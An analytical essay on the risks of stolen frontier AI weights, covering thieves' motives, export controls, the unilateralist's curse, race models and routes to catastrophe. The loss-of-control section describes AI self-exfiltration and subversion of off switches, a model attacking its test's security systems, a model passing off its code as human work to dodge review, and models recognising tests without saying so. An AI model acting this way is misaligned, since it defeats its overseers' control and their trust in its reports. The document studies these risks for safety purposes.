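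Banerjee's argument is convincing for released models. It is weaker for a system that the developer held back as dangerous, because the developer has a strong reason not to release it in response to the theft, so the thief might have the only version for sale. Criminals might also pay extra for a model without safeguards, but only if it was clearly better than the altered open-weight models they can download for free.

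The thief could sell the file to another state. Banerjee suggests that a country might pay more than $100 million, ten times the budget of an OC4 operation, but he doubts the weights are worth that much. The buyer would have as much trouble selling access as the thief, and would learn little about how to build the next model. He thinks weights reveal little beyond the architecture (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest they reveal more), though a model trained on its developer's internal documents might describe the company's secret methods when asked.

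Some recipients would want to use the system rather than profit from it. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance, weapons development and bioterrorism, which are all easier without safeguards. Activists might publish a stolen model because they believe AI should be open to everyone. Banerjee considers this very unlikely, because few activists could break into a leading developer, and a state would not want the world to know what it had stolen. But the person who posted LLaMA online did not have to break in, because they had access to a copy. Once a model is online, thousands of groups can decide whether to run it.

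A state that is behind in AI perhaps has the strongest motive to steal a model, because it could use the model to speed up its own research. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster. A state that stole it could use it in secret and might overtake the country it had stolen from. He adds that the attacker might get only one chance, because developers would tighten security after a theft, though he would not be surprised if there were many chances. An attacker who expects only one has a reason to wait for the most valuable model. That model is likely to be unreleased, possibly because the developer doesn't trust it.

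### What export controls can limit

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. It also restricts exports to Russia. A country that steals a model may be unable to run it on a large scale if it cannot get enough chips.

Export controls on chips are much less effective against someone who needs only a few servers. A front company in another country can buy or rent 32 chips, and a criminal group in a country without restrictions can rent them like any other customer. China's large developers already have enough hardware to train and run trillion-parameter models. vLLM's guide to Kimi K2 states the minimum hardware for running the model in terms of H800s, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with the first version of the controls.

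Restrictions on the newest chips raise the cost of running a system. One copy of K3 fits on eight MI355Xs but takes 32 H200s, which means three extra servers. Needing those would not stop a determined recipient, but a recipient who wanted 3,000 copies would need 9,000 extra servers and the power to run them. Export controls therefore do more to prevent a country from using a stolen system to speed up its research than to prevent a small group from misusing it.

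Limits on a country's access to chips might also make theft more attractive. Training a frontier model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a country with too few chips to train its own has more to gain from stealing a finished one.

### Whether published models make theft pointless

There may be little reason to steal a model if a similar one will be free in a few months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. On the index it used, which combines many tests of ability, the gap was eight points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On hacking tasks, AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A more recent estimate, on Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*,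 put the lag at six to seven months in October.

A criminal who wants a model that is already on sale would usually do better to wait for a comparable open-weight model than to spend months breaking into a laboratory. The wait may be longer than it looks, because *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that badly hosted open models can make the gap look larger than it is on private tests.

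A model that is only months behind can also be much less capable. In the joint test by CAISI and AISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 was also tested on 41 known software flaws and never produced an exploit that let the attacker run any code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. AISI warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps in hacking ability of April 2026. The later test of Zhipu's open-weight model, which the House committees described, suggests that it matched those jumps in about five months, at least at building exploits.

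AISI describes the five-month lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before others get the same ability without safeguards. A theft on the day a model is finished would remove that time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports one critic's point that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Defenders already have little time. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

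Having a stolen model for even a few months could also matter in a rivalry between states. If Banerjee's imaginary model made research five times faster, four months with it would produce as much progress as 20 months without it. A shortage of chips for experiments would reduce the gain.

The sceptic's argument is weakest for unreleased systems. If a developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and open-weight models take another four months to catch up, a thief who took it at the start is ten months ahead of everyone who waited. Other developers may also take longer to catch up with a model they cannot query, because they cannot distil it. The stolen copy would also have any fault that made the original developer stop, which an equally capable model published later by another developer might not have.

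## Why a group would judge a flawed system good enough to run

When a developer has decided against running a system, its theft adds danger only if someone else decides to run it. They might do so because they want different things, think the fault is minor, have never seen the evidence for it, or expect a rival to run the system if they don't.

An invented example shows how each of these reasons can reverse the decision. Suppose the developer sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster, which it counts as a loss of 100, and a 90 per cent chance that the system works, which it counts as a gain of 5. Running the system has an expected value of −10 + 4.5 = −5.5. Waiting has a value of 0, so the developer waits.

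| Who decides | What differs from the developer | Value of running | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nothing | −5.5 | 0 |
| Recipient with different values | Counts the disaster as a loss of 40, because most victims would be foreigners | +0.5 | 0 |
| Recipient with different beliefs | Has seen the same evidence but thinks the chance of disaster is 4% | +0.8 | 0 |
| Recipient with missing knowledge | Thinks the chance is 1%, because its own brief tests found nothing | +3.95 | 0 |
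| Recipient who fears a rival | Sees a 50% chance that a rival will run the system first | −5.5 | −7.25 |

In the last row, running the system first stops the rival from running it, and the recipient loses 5 if the rival succeeds. Under these assumptions, a recipient that agrees with the developer about everything else will run the system if it thinks the rival is more than 38 per cent likely to do so.

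### Four reasons to go ahead

Groups can also differ in how much they value success. If the recipient in the example valued success at 15 rather than 5, running the system would be worth +3.5, even if it shared the developer's view of the danger. A government losing a war might value success that highly. Indifference to foreigners' suffering matters less as the possible disaster grows, because a large enough disaster would also kill the recipient's own people.

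People who want the same things can still disagree about how dangerous an action is. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but it took only one who thought it harmless, and the descendants of such rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

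The reason most closely tied to theft is that the group lacks the developer's test results, which are not in the weights file. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 long tasks. A developer that watches 5,000 tasks has a 99 per cent chance of seeing this at least once, but a recipient that tries 100 has only a 10 per cent chance. Even a recipient that sees the behaviour may blame its own improvised set-up.

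A thief who also takes the test records gets some of the warnings, though perhaps not enough. Yudkowsky doubted that a brilliant programmer with only ordinary caution could succeed by following any written scheme for alignment. He expected some of the scheme's ideas to be wrong, so somebody would have to notice the problems before they caused a disaster.

Fear of a rival can change the mind of someone who fully understands a technology's danger. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he vowed to tell nobody because he thought the discovery threatened mankind. He changed his mind when war broke out, since the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had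 overestimated the German threat.

These reasons can also strengthen one another. *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems*, a blog post about artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), describes a scenario in which the United States and China have both built safe systems. Russia panics and hurries to build its own, possibly with stolen know-how and black-market chips. Its scientists lack the others' expertise, and because the system looks safe to them, they gradually trust it with more of the government's work. The story isn't evidence, but it plausibly describes how fear could leave a recipient with less time to find what it doesn't know.

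### Yudkowsky's premises

Yudkowsky's 2017 argument about stolen code combines missing judgement with fear. He concluded that a leak to several major actors, such as state intelligence agencies, had "an extremely good chance of destroying the world". The argument, outlined earlier, has four premises:

1. For at least a year, the leading project has an AGI that it cannot yet align even for a minimal task.
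2. During that year, anyone with the code can remove its safety features, make it more capable at the cost of making it harder to understand, run it at full power and destroy the world immediately.
3. If several states have the code, the leadership of at least one "will not reprise the alignment debate correctly". It will fail, in other words, to work out for itself how dangerous the system is.
4. Each of these states fears the others.

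The premise about a year contains two claims, that a dangerous period exists and that it is long. Developers sometimes have systems that they don't trust other people to use. The developer of Mythos Preview, the American model discussed earlier, judged it too dangerous for general release. That decision was about what customers might do with a capable model, so it doesn't show that the developer was unable to align it.

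Even during a long dangerous period, theft matters less if other groups can soon build similar systems themselves. Five months after Mythos Preview, Zhipu's newest open-weight model could reportedly build software exploits about as well. If the leading project needs a year to make its system safe and other groups catch up in five months, those groups will have dangerous systems for the last seven months even if nobody steals anything. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by requiring a good project to have a lead of at least a year, and preferably two. His argument for security therefore works best for a developer that is far ahead, and few are today.

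For current models, the weakest premise is that a recipient could quickly turn the system into a world-destroying one. Yudkowsky imagined a developer that had deliberately limited its AGI's abilities to keep it understandable, so a recipient could gain a lot by removing those limits. Today's developers mostly try to make their models as capable as they can, so there may be much less hidden ability to release. Speed matters too, because a disaster that takes months to develop gives other people time to notice.

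The chance that at least one state would misjudge the danger depends on how many states have the system and how likely each is to misjudge it. If "an extremely good chance" means 90 per cent, and the states judge independently, each of three states would have to be about 54 per cent likely to misjudge the danger. With five states, each would have to be about 37 per cent likely to do so.

Yudkowsky would probably have accepted such figures. He thought that people with ordinary caution could not recognise the deeper kind that alignment requires, so almost any new project would lack it. He also wrote that an exception in 2017 would essentially have to depend on trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares. Readers with more confidence in other people's judgement should use lower figures. The number of states involved could be small, since few can carry out the most demanding thefts, but it could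 grow if other states steal the system from the thief.

The premise about fear does not require the states to know who else has a copy. A state that has broken into a laboratory knows the defences can be breached, and can guess that others have broken in too. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a similar situation as a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which each side has a reason to attack first though all would be better off if nobody did. In the essay, several groups have AGIs that reliably follow orders, so the danger comes from the groups' rivalry rather than from a fault in the systems.

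*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the least scrupulous group will move first, because more ethical people hesitate to risk mass destruction. One of its reasons for doubt is that nuclear-armed states have been in a similar standoff for decades without destroying one another, although there are only nine of them. A commenter objected that, if the first attack wins, a well-meaning group could use the same power to prevent anyone else from building AGI. The author agreed in principle, but thought that this might be very bloody and that the worst group might do it first.

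The comparison fits a flawed system less well, because attacking first has to benefit the attacker, and a group that attacks with a flawed system may become its first victim. If running the system would not stop the rival, a second group that runs it only adds a second risk.

States also have other ways to deal with a feared rival. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. A state that could disable its rival's project would have less reason to run a system it did not trust. But a state can only sabotage a project it can find, and a secret recipient with a few rented servers is much harder to find than a large data centre.

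### The unilateralist's curse

Someone may run a harmful system even if every group that has it means well and no group fears another. Bostrom and colleagues call this tendency the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each of several groups can act without the others' agreement. The group with the most favourable estimate of the system then decides for everyone, and the most favourable of many estimates is likely to be too favourable. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the item is worth.

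Suppose the true value to the world of running the system is *V*, which is negative. Each of *N* holders (groups with a copy) estimates this value with a random error, and runs the system if its estimate is above zero. That happens when its error is larger than −*V*. If the chance of such an error is *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance that all *N* hold back is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

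Suppose that *V* is −1 and that the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A holder then goes ahead if it overestimates *V* by more than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time.

| Number of holders | Chance that at least one runs the system |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Each of the ten holders is as careful and well-meaning as the single holder in the top row. If all ten acted on the average of their estimates, the chance of running the system would be less than 0.1 per cent.

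In a theft, the developer has already decided not to run the system, so only the recipients' estimates matter. The chance that at least one of them runs it is 16 per cent with one recipient, 50 per cent with four and 79 per cent with nine. A public leak is therefore much worse than a theft by one state that keeps the file to itself.

Different values make the outcome worse by lowering the threshold for running the system. A recipient who wants the prize more, or cares less about the harm, might run the system if its estimate is above −0.5 rather than above 0. Such a recipient runs it 31 per cent of the time. If a developer and one such recipient have both yet to decide, the chance that at least one runs the system is 42 per cent, compared with 29 per cent if both use the developer's threshold.

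A recipient who knows less than the developer makes larger errors. If the standard deviation of those errors is 2 rather than 1, a recipient with the developer's values also goes ahead 31 per cent of the time. The difference is greatest for very bad systems. If the true value is −3, the chance that at least one of ten holders runs the system is about 1 per cent when they know as much as the developer, and 50 per cent when they make the larger errors. Good test results are therefore most useful for preventing the worst mistakes, and a thief who takes only the weights does not have those results.

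Adding holders raises the risk less than the model predicts if they tend to make the same mistakes, which could happen if they have read the same research and run the same public tests. If the correlation between any two holders' errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of five runs the system falls from 58 to 41 per cent. If they all make exactly the same error, the chance stays at 16 per cent however many holders there are.

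The percentages are only illustrations, because nobody can measure the true value of running a system on a scale like this one. But the direction of each effect is fairly certain, and reducing the number of holders lowers the risk even if nobody's judgement improves. Some people would go further and merge the developers into a single project, but Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that this would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

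### When every run is a separate risk

The curse assumes that running the system has the same value whoever does it, and that what matters is whether at least one group goes ahead. But the harm may also depend on details of each run, such as the system's tools, its instructions and whether it meets an unusual situation. If each run has an independent 5 per cent chance of disaster, five runs have a 23 per cent chance of at least one disaster (1 − 0.95⁵).

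This can happen even if all five groups correctly estimate the risk at 5 per cent, because each may still decide that the benefits justify it. Better information would not reduce the total risk unless it persuaded some of them to hold back.

This calculation does not apply to every set of copies. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the weights contain a fault that would cause disaster wherever they run, five copies carry the same 5 per cent risk as one, because either all of them have the fault or none does. Treating the risks as separate is more accurate for stolen insights, because each recipient trains a new system that may have its own fault. It is also more accurate for a stolen model that is dangerous only in certain circumstances, because each additional operator creates more of those circumstances.

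### Fear as a race

Fear can make a group take risks that it fully understands. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this with a model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

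A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0, it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose every team knows the others' abilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by a gap *g*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *g*. Winning would then be worth slightly less than *s* − *g* to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake if *s* is at most *g* / *e*. The leader chooses that level, which rises with its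 lead and falls with enmity, or full safety if the gap is larger than the enmity.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when abilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1.

| Teams | No team knows any team's ability, even its own | Each team knows only its own ability | Every team knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
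| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. For example, with abilities from 0 to 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five.

Knowing teams' abilities increases the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. When teams know nobody's ability, including their own, the danger is never higher than in the other two columns. Less enmity also reduces the danger. For three teams with abilities from 0 to 2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chances in the table from 33 to 0 per cent, from 50 to 25 per cent and from 53 to 32 per cent.

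The model doesn't include theft, but theft would change several of its inputs. For example, it can add a team or shrink the leader's lead. If enmity is 1 and everyone knows every team's ability, a team that leads by 0.6 has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If a theft halves that lead, the chance rises to 70 per cent. If the thief becomes the developer's equal, the lead disappears and the developer takes no precautions.

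That last result is too extreme to take literally, since a recipient with the same weights may have fewer chips and less skill. Still, when two groups have the same system, one of the few ways to get ahead is to spend less time testing and repairing it before using it. Theft can therefore make the original developer less careful too.

A developer that doesn't know its system was stolen still believes it has its old lead, and may continue to take its time. Developers have good reasons to detect thefts, such as fixing the weakness the thief used, but discovering a theft may also make them hurry, which could speed up the race.

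Armstrong and colleagues assume that the winner takes everything and that only the winner's precautions matter. A developer that expects several companies or countries to share the market has less reason to race. They also assume that every team knows how much danger its choices create, so their model shows that fear of losing can lead teams to take risks even when they understand the danger.

### Recipients who want to survive

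A recipient wants to protect its own life and interests, so it has a reason to test a stolen system before relying on it. This is a good objection to the idea that thieves would knowingly run a system that will kill them. But self-interest gives little protection when the recipient lacks knowledge, because a recipient that believes the system is safe sees no conflict between running it and surviving. In the race model, too, the teams all dislike disaster but still take risks.

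A group that obtains a stolen system could even be more careful than the developer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out ways to reduce the risks if the American government takes direct control of AGI development. Under its proposals, such a project would keep assessing whether it is on track to control systems more intelligent than people, and would preserve the option of turning away from rapid development if the evidence suggests that it cannot proceed safely. Another state could adopt similar rules for a system it has stolen, and might keep the system in a laboratory to study the flaw.

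If the only recipient of a stolen system is careful, the theft might do little harm. When there are several recipients, a careful one can decide not to run its own copy, but it cannot prevent a careless one from running another unless it has the power to stop the others. Each additional recipient can therefore raise the chance that somebody runs the system. A careful recipient could also fail to protect its copy from the next thief.

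### Developers who are reckless themselves

The argument so far assumes a developer that knows about the fault and holds back, but many developers might not. Yudkowsky's 2017 document supports this doubt. He wrote that there was "no good guy group in AGI" and listed trustworthy command among his requirements, alongside security. He wanted the technical leaders to be ready to erase the disks if their own board suddenly tried to publish the AI, a danger that security against outsiders would not prevent.

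How much a theft adds to the risk therefore depends on how careful the developer is. Suppose that a recipient has a 16 per cent chance of running a bad system, independently of what the developer does. If a careful developer has a 2 per cent chance of running it, the theft raises the chance that at least one of them does so from 2 to about 18 per cent. If a reckless developer has a 60 per cent chance, the theft raises it from 60 to about 66 per cent. Preventing theft still helps in the second case, but making the developer more careful would help much more.

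Theft from a reckless developer might make the world safer if the thief found the system's fault and warned everyone. But the developer would still have its copy, and might have another reason to hurry if the thief was a rival. A whistleblower could give the same warning by revealing the test results, without giving anyone else the weights.

### What the historical record suggests

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the fear of people acting alone. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that it is unclear whether more conformity would have made the past better. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought a leak would do no good, and if he had deferred to them, the public would not have seen the papers.

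"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" replies that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones. It adds that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that a new technology needs more people who act alone.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives a more useful answer by considering when the curse matters. He argues that a researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. Societies have many institutions that catch individual mistakes this way. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he gives future AI, as opposed to the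 AI of 2016, as an example of all three.

On this view, theft is especially dangerous because it removes a system from the oversight of institutions that might correct a mistake. A recipient who hides the system from its owner also hides it from regulators, outside testers and critics. Ellsberg's case is different because he gave the public information that it could judge, whereas a secret recipient keeps the information and makes the decision itself.

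### Remedies that a secret thief can avoid

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. When people are acting for the common good and know that any one of them could act alone, each should be reluctant enough to act alone that the unilateralist's curse would disappear if everyone followed the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people could achieve this by discussing the decision, adjusting their own estimates, or letting somebody else decide.

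The most natural remedy is for the holders of a dangerous system to discuss whether to run it, which could work between known developers. But a secret thief would have to admit to the theft to join the discussion, and the developer cannot invite a thief it doesn't know about. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that holders may be unable to identify one another and that sharing the relevant information can be dangerous. For instance, to explain why nobody should run the system, developers might have to reveal how to make it do harm.

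Holders can also leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until scientists discussed its safety and agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. The scientists who paused had reputations to protect and expected to keep working together. A thief has already broken the law, and the other holders can't include the thief in a vote if they don't know about the theft.

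States may have no common law to defer to. If each state follows only its own rules, the state that thinks most highly of the system is the most likely to allow it, so the curse applies to governments too. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a nation that wants to vote on a risky project but will go ahead whatever the result. The other nations can exclude it from the vote, but that doesn't stop it from acting.

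The remaining remedy requires no contact with the other holders, so a thief could use it in secret. Each holder asks what it would believe if every other holder had decided against running the system, and acts on that belief. In an example in which the true values and the errors have the same spread, two holders do best if each acts only when its estimate is above 0.54, and four do best if each acts only when its estimate is above 1.

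*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* examines how much this helps in a group of 15 people who each have a 75 per cent chance of judging correctly whether an action is good. If everyone follows their own judgement, a bad action goes ahead about 99 per cent of the time. If everyone also reasons about what the others' restraint implies, a person who thinks the action is good takes it about 15 per cent of the time, and the paper's formulas imply that a bad action then goes ahead about 43 per cent of the time. A majority vote, which requires the group to communicate, would allow it less than 2 per cent of the time.

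A recipient of a withheld system has better evidence than these 15 people, because it may know that the developer held back. Suppose that a system is equally likely to be good or bad before anyone tests it, and that the developer's judgement is right 90 per cent of the time and the recipient's 75 per cent. If the recipient thinks the system is good but knows that the developer thought it was bad, the chance that it is good is only 25 per cent (odds of 3 to 1 multiplied by odds of 1 to 9 give 1 to 3). A sensible recipient that shared the developer's aims would not run it.

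A developer's decision to hold back a system warns a recipient only if the recipient knows the reason for it. Companies also delay products because they are short of chips or want to time a launch. A developer could remove some of the doubt by publishing an account of the fault, which would also warn recipients the developer cannot identify. A recipient that shared the developer's aims might then hold back too. A hostile government might suspect that the warning was a bluff to protect the developer's lead, or might believe it and run the system anyway because it feared a rival.

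## How running a stolen system could end in catastrophe

A recipient who ignores or never hears the developer's warning has a running system, but that alone is far from a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold for catastrophe at several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. A stolen system might lead to harm on that scale in four ways. The recipient could lose control of it, use it for mass killing or destruction, or use it to seize or keep power. The theft could also erase the original developer's lead, so that both sides hurry and neglect safety.

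### Losing control of the system

Loss of control would probably begin with ordinary use. The recipient connects the model to tools and gives it a long task. If the first results are good, they give it more access and watch it less. If the developer decided not to deploy the model because it sometimes used forbidden means to complete a task, then sooner or later it will do so again while it has a network connection and working passwords.

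*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes several degrees to which operators could lose control of an AI. In partial subversion, the AI gets enough of its operators' computing power to run unmonitored work, and the operators either don't notice or can't regain control without shutting the computers down. In full subversion, it also controls the off switches, so people would have to physically alter the machines to stop it. In self-exfiltration, the AI has copied itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant to keep it, so switching off the original does little to stop it.

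Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI at large could behave like North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking. It could spread copies of itself across scattered data centres, steal money to pay for larger projects, and blackmail people with what it found in their messages. In the simplest path to catastrophe they describe, it hacks humanoid robots and uses them to release biological weapons.

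All this requires a model that can work alone for months, break into well-maintained computers and hide from people who are looking for it. It also requires a tendency to cross boundaries, and there is good evidence that some models have one. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave its models the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. Training can apparently remove the behaviour, at least under test conditions, but someone who had stolen the older model would still have one that attempts these attacks.

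Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model as of June, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal. In one case inside the company, it tried to pass off its code as a person's work to avoid a second review. There were also signs that the model often recognised when it was being tested, sometimes without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Anthropic detected the unmentioned cases by measuring activity inside the network. A group that received a stolen model would have the weights and could do the same, but only with the right specialists. Without them, a few days of good behaviour would be weak evidence of how the model would act in real use.

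Anthropic still rates the risk of serious harm from the model's own misaligned actions as very low. That rating is for a model that Anthropic runs and monitors, so it doesn't apply to a stolen copy that someone else runs.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, grade losses of control by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. By this standard, the known incidents so far look like deviations. No model has been publicly shown to survive for long against people determined to remove it, so the claim that a forbidden shortcut could lead to a lasting loss of control remains a forecast.

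Theft makes each step on that path easier. OpenAI runs Astra with classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it automatically, but a recipient would have to build its own from scratch. A recipient who discovers that the system has escaped also has a reason not to warn others, because doing so would mean admitting to the theft.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Someone who wants to kill on a large scale has to choose an agent, make or obtain it, check that it works and spread it. A failure at any stage can end the attempt. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo completed every stage with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, killing 13 people on the Tokyo subway and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI guidance could help a similar group do far more harm, especially with a pathogen, which multiplies by itself after a small release.

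*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with the laboratory part. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. Together, their tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless. The participants had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could consult the leading models of the day with their safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

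Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent), but the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, though its results make a very large one unlikely. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

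The trial is more relevant to theft than most tests of commercial products because its models ran without classifiers, as a stolen model would. But the models date from mid-2025, and the participants were beginners. Anthropic tested a stronger model, Mythos 5, with better-trained users.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with, say, a science degree to produce and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models, and it believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

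A harmless exercise produced the result that pointed most strongly towards CB-2. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Other results suggested limits to the model's abilities. When five teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, every plan had critical gaps. The model rarely came up with new ideas, and it carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic did not test any of the designs in a laboratory, so nobody knows whether they would work.

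Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* objects that most of the case relies on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, the results could be wrong in either direction.

According to Anthropic's document, a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting at the unrestricted biological abilities of Mythos 5, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic doesn't think such states are making this a priority now. They also have a reason to hold back, since a pandemic would reach their own people. The groups most likely to want indiscriminate killing mostly lack trained staff and money, which leaves them closer to the beginners in the trial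 than to the well-resourced teams that worry Anthropic. The danger grows if future models need less expertise from their users, or if a group like Aum Shinrikyo recruits more scientists.

### Cyberattack

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, the top threshold, which none of its earlier models had reached. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

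Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of a well-protected operating system.

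OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Theft is one good reason for this rule, because a stolen model is just as dangerous if it was never released. It may even be more useful to a thief than the product is to a customer. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking, but a thief running a stolen copy would not face these interruptions.

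To kill millions of people, an attacker with a working attack would still have to enter power or water systems in many places, cause physical damage faster than the operators could respond, and prevent quick repairs. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some electrical transformers take years to replace, and that utilities often run old software that they can't update without stopping the plant. OpenAI's published tests, which were on browsers and operating systems, are strong evidence that an attacker with Astra could break into systems in many places, but not that the attacker could keep a country without power for months.

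### Taking power, or keeping it

To stay in power, a ruler needs the cooperation of police, censors, soldiers and clerks, any of whom can refuse. An AI system that does their work removes that check. A ruler who obtained a stolen model would use it in the security services to read messages and identify opponents, and would gradually dismiss people whose loyalty was in doubt. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

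Current models already read and sort text well enough to do much of the work of surveillance. The main requirement is computing power on the scale of a data centre, so states can do this but small groups can't. A regime that only wants surveillance has little need to steal a model, because it can use an open-weight one or build its own. A stolen system would help a regime most with work that requires judgement those models lack, such as planning a purge or running a ministry without its staff.

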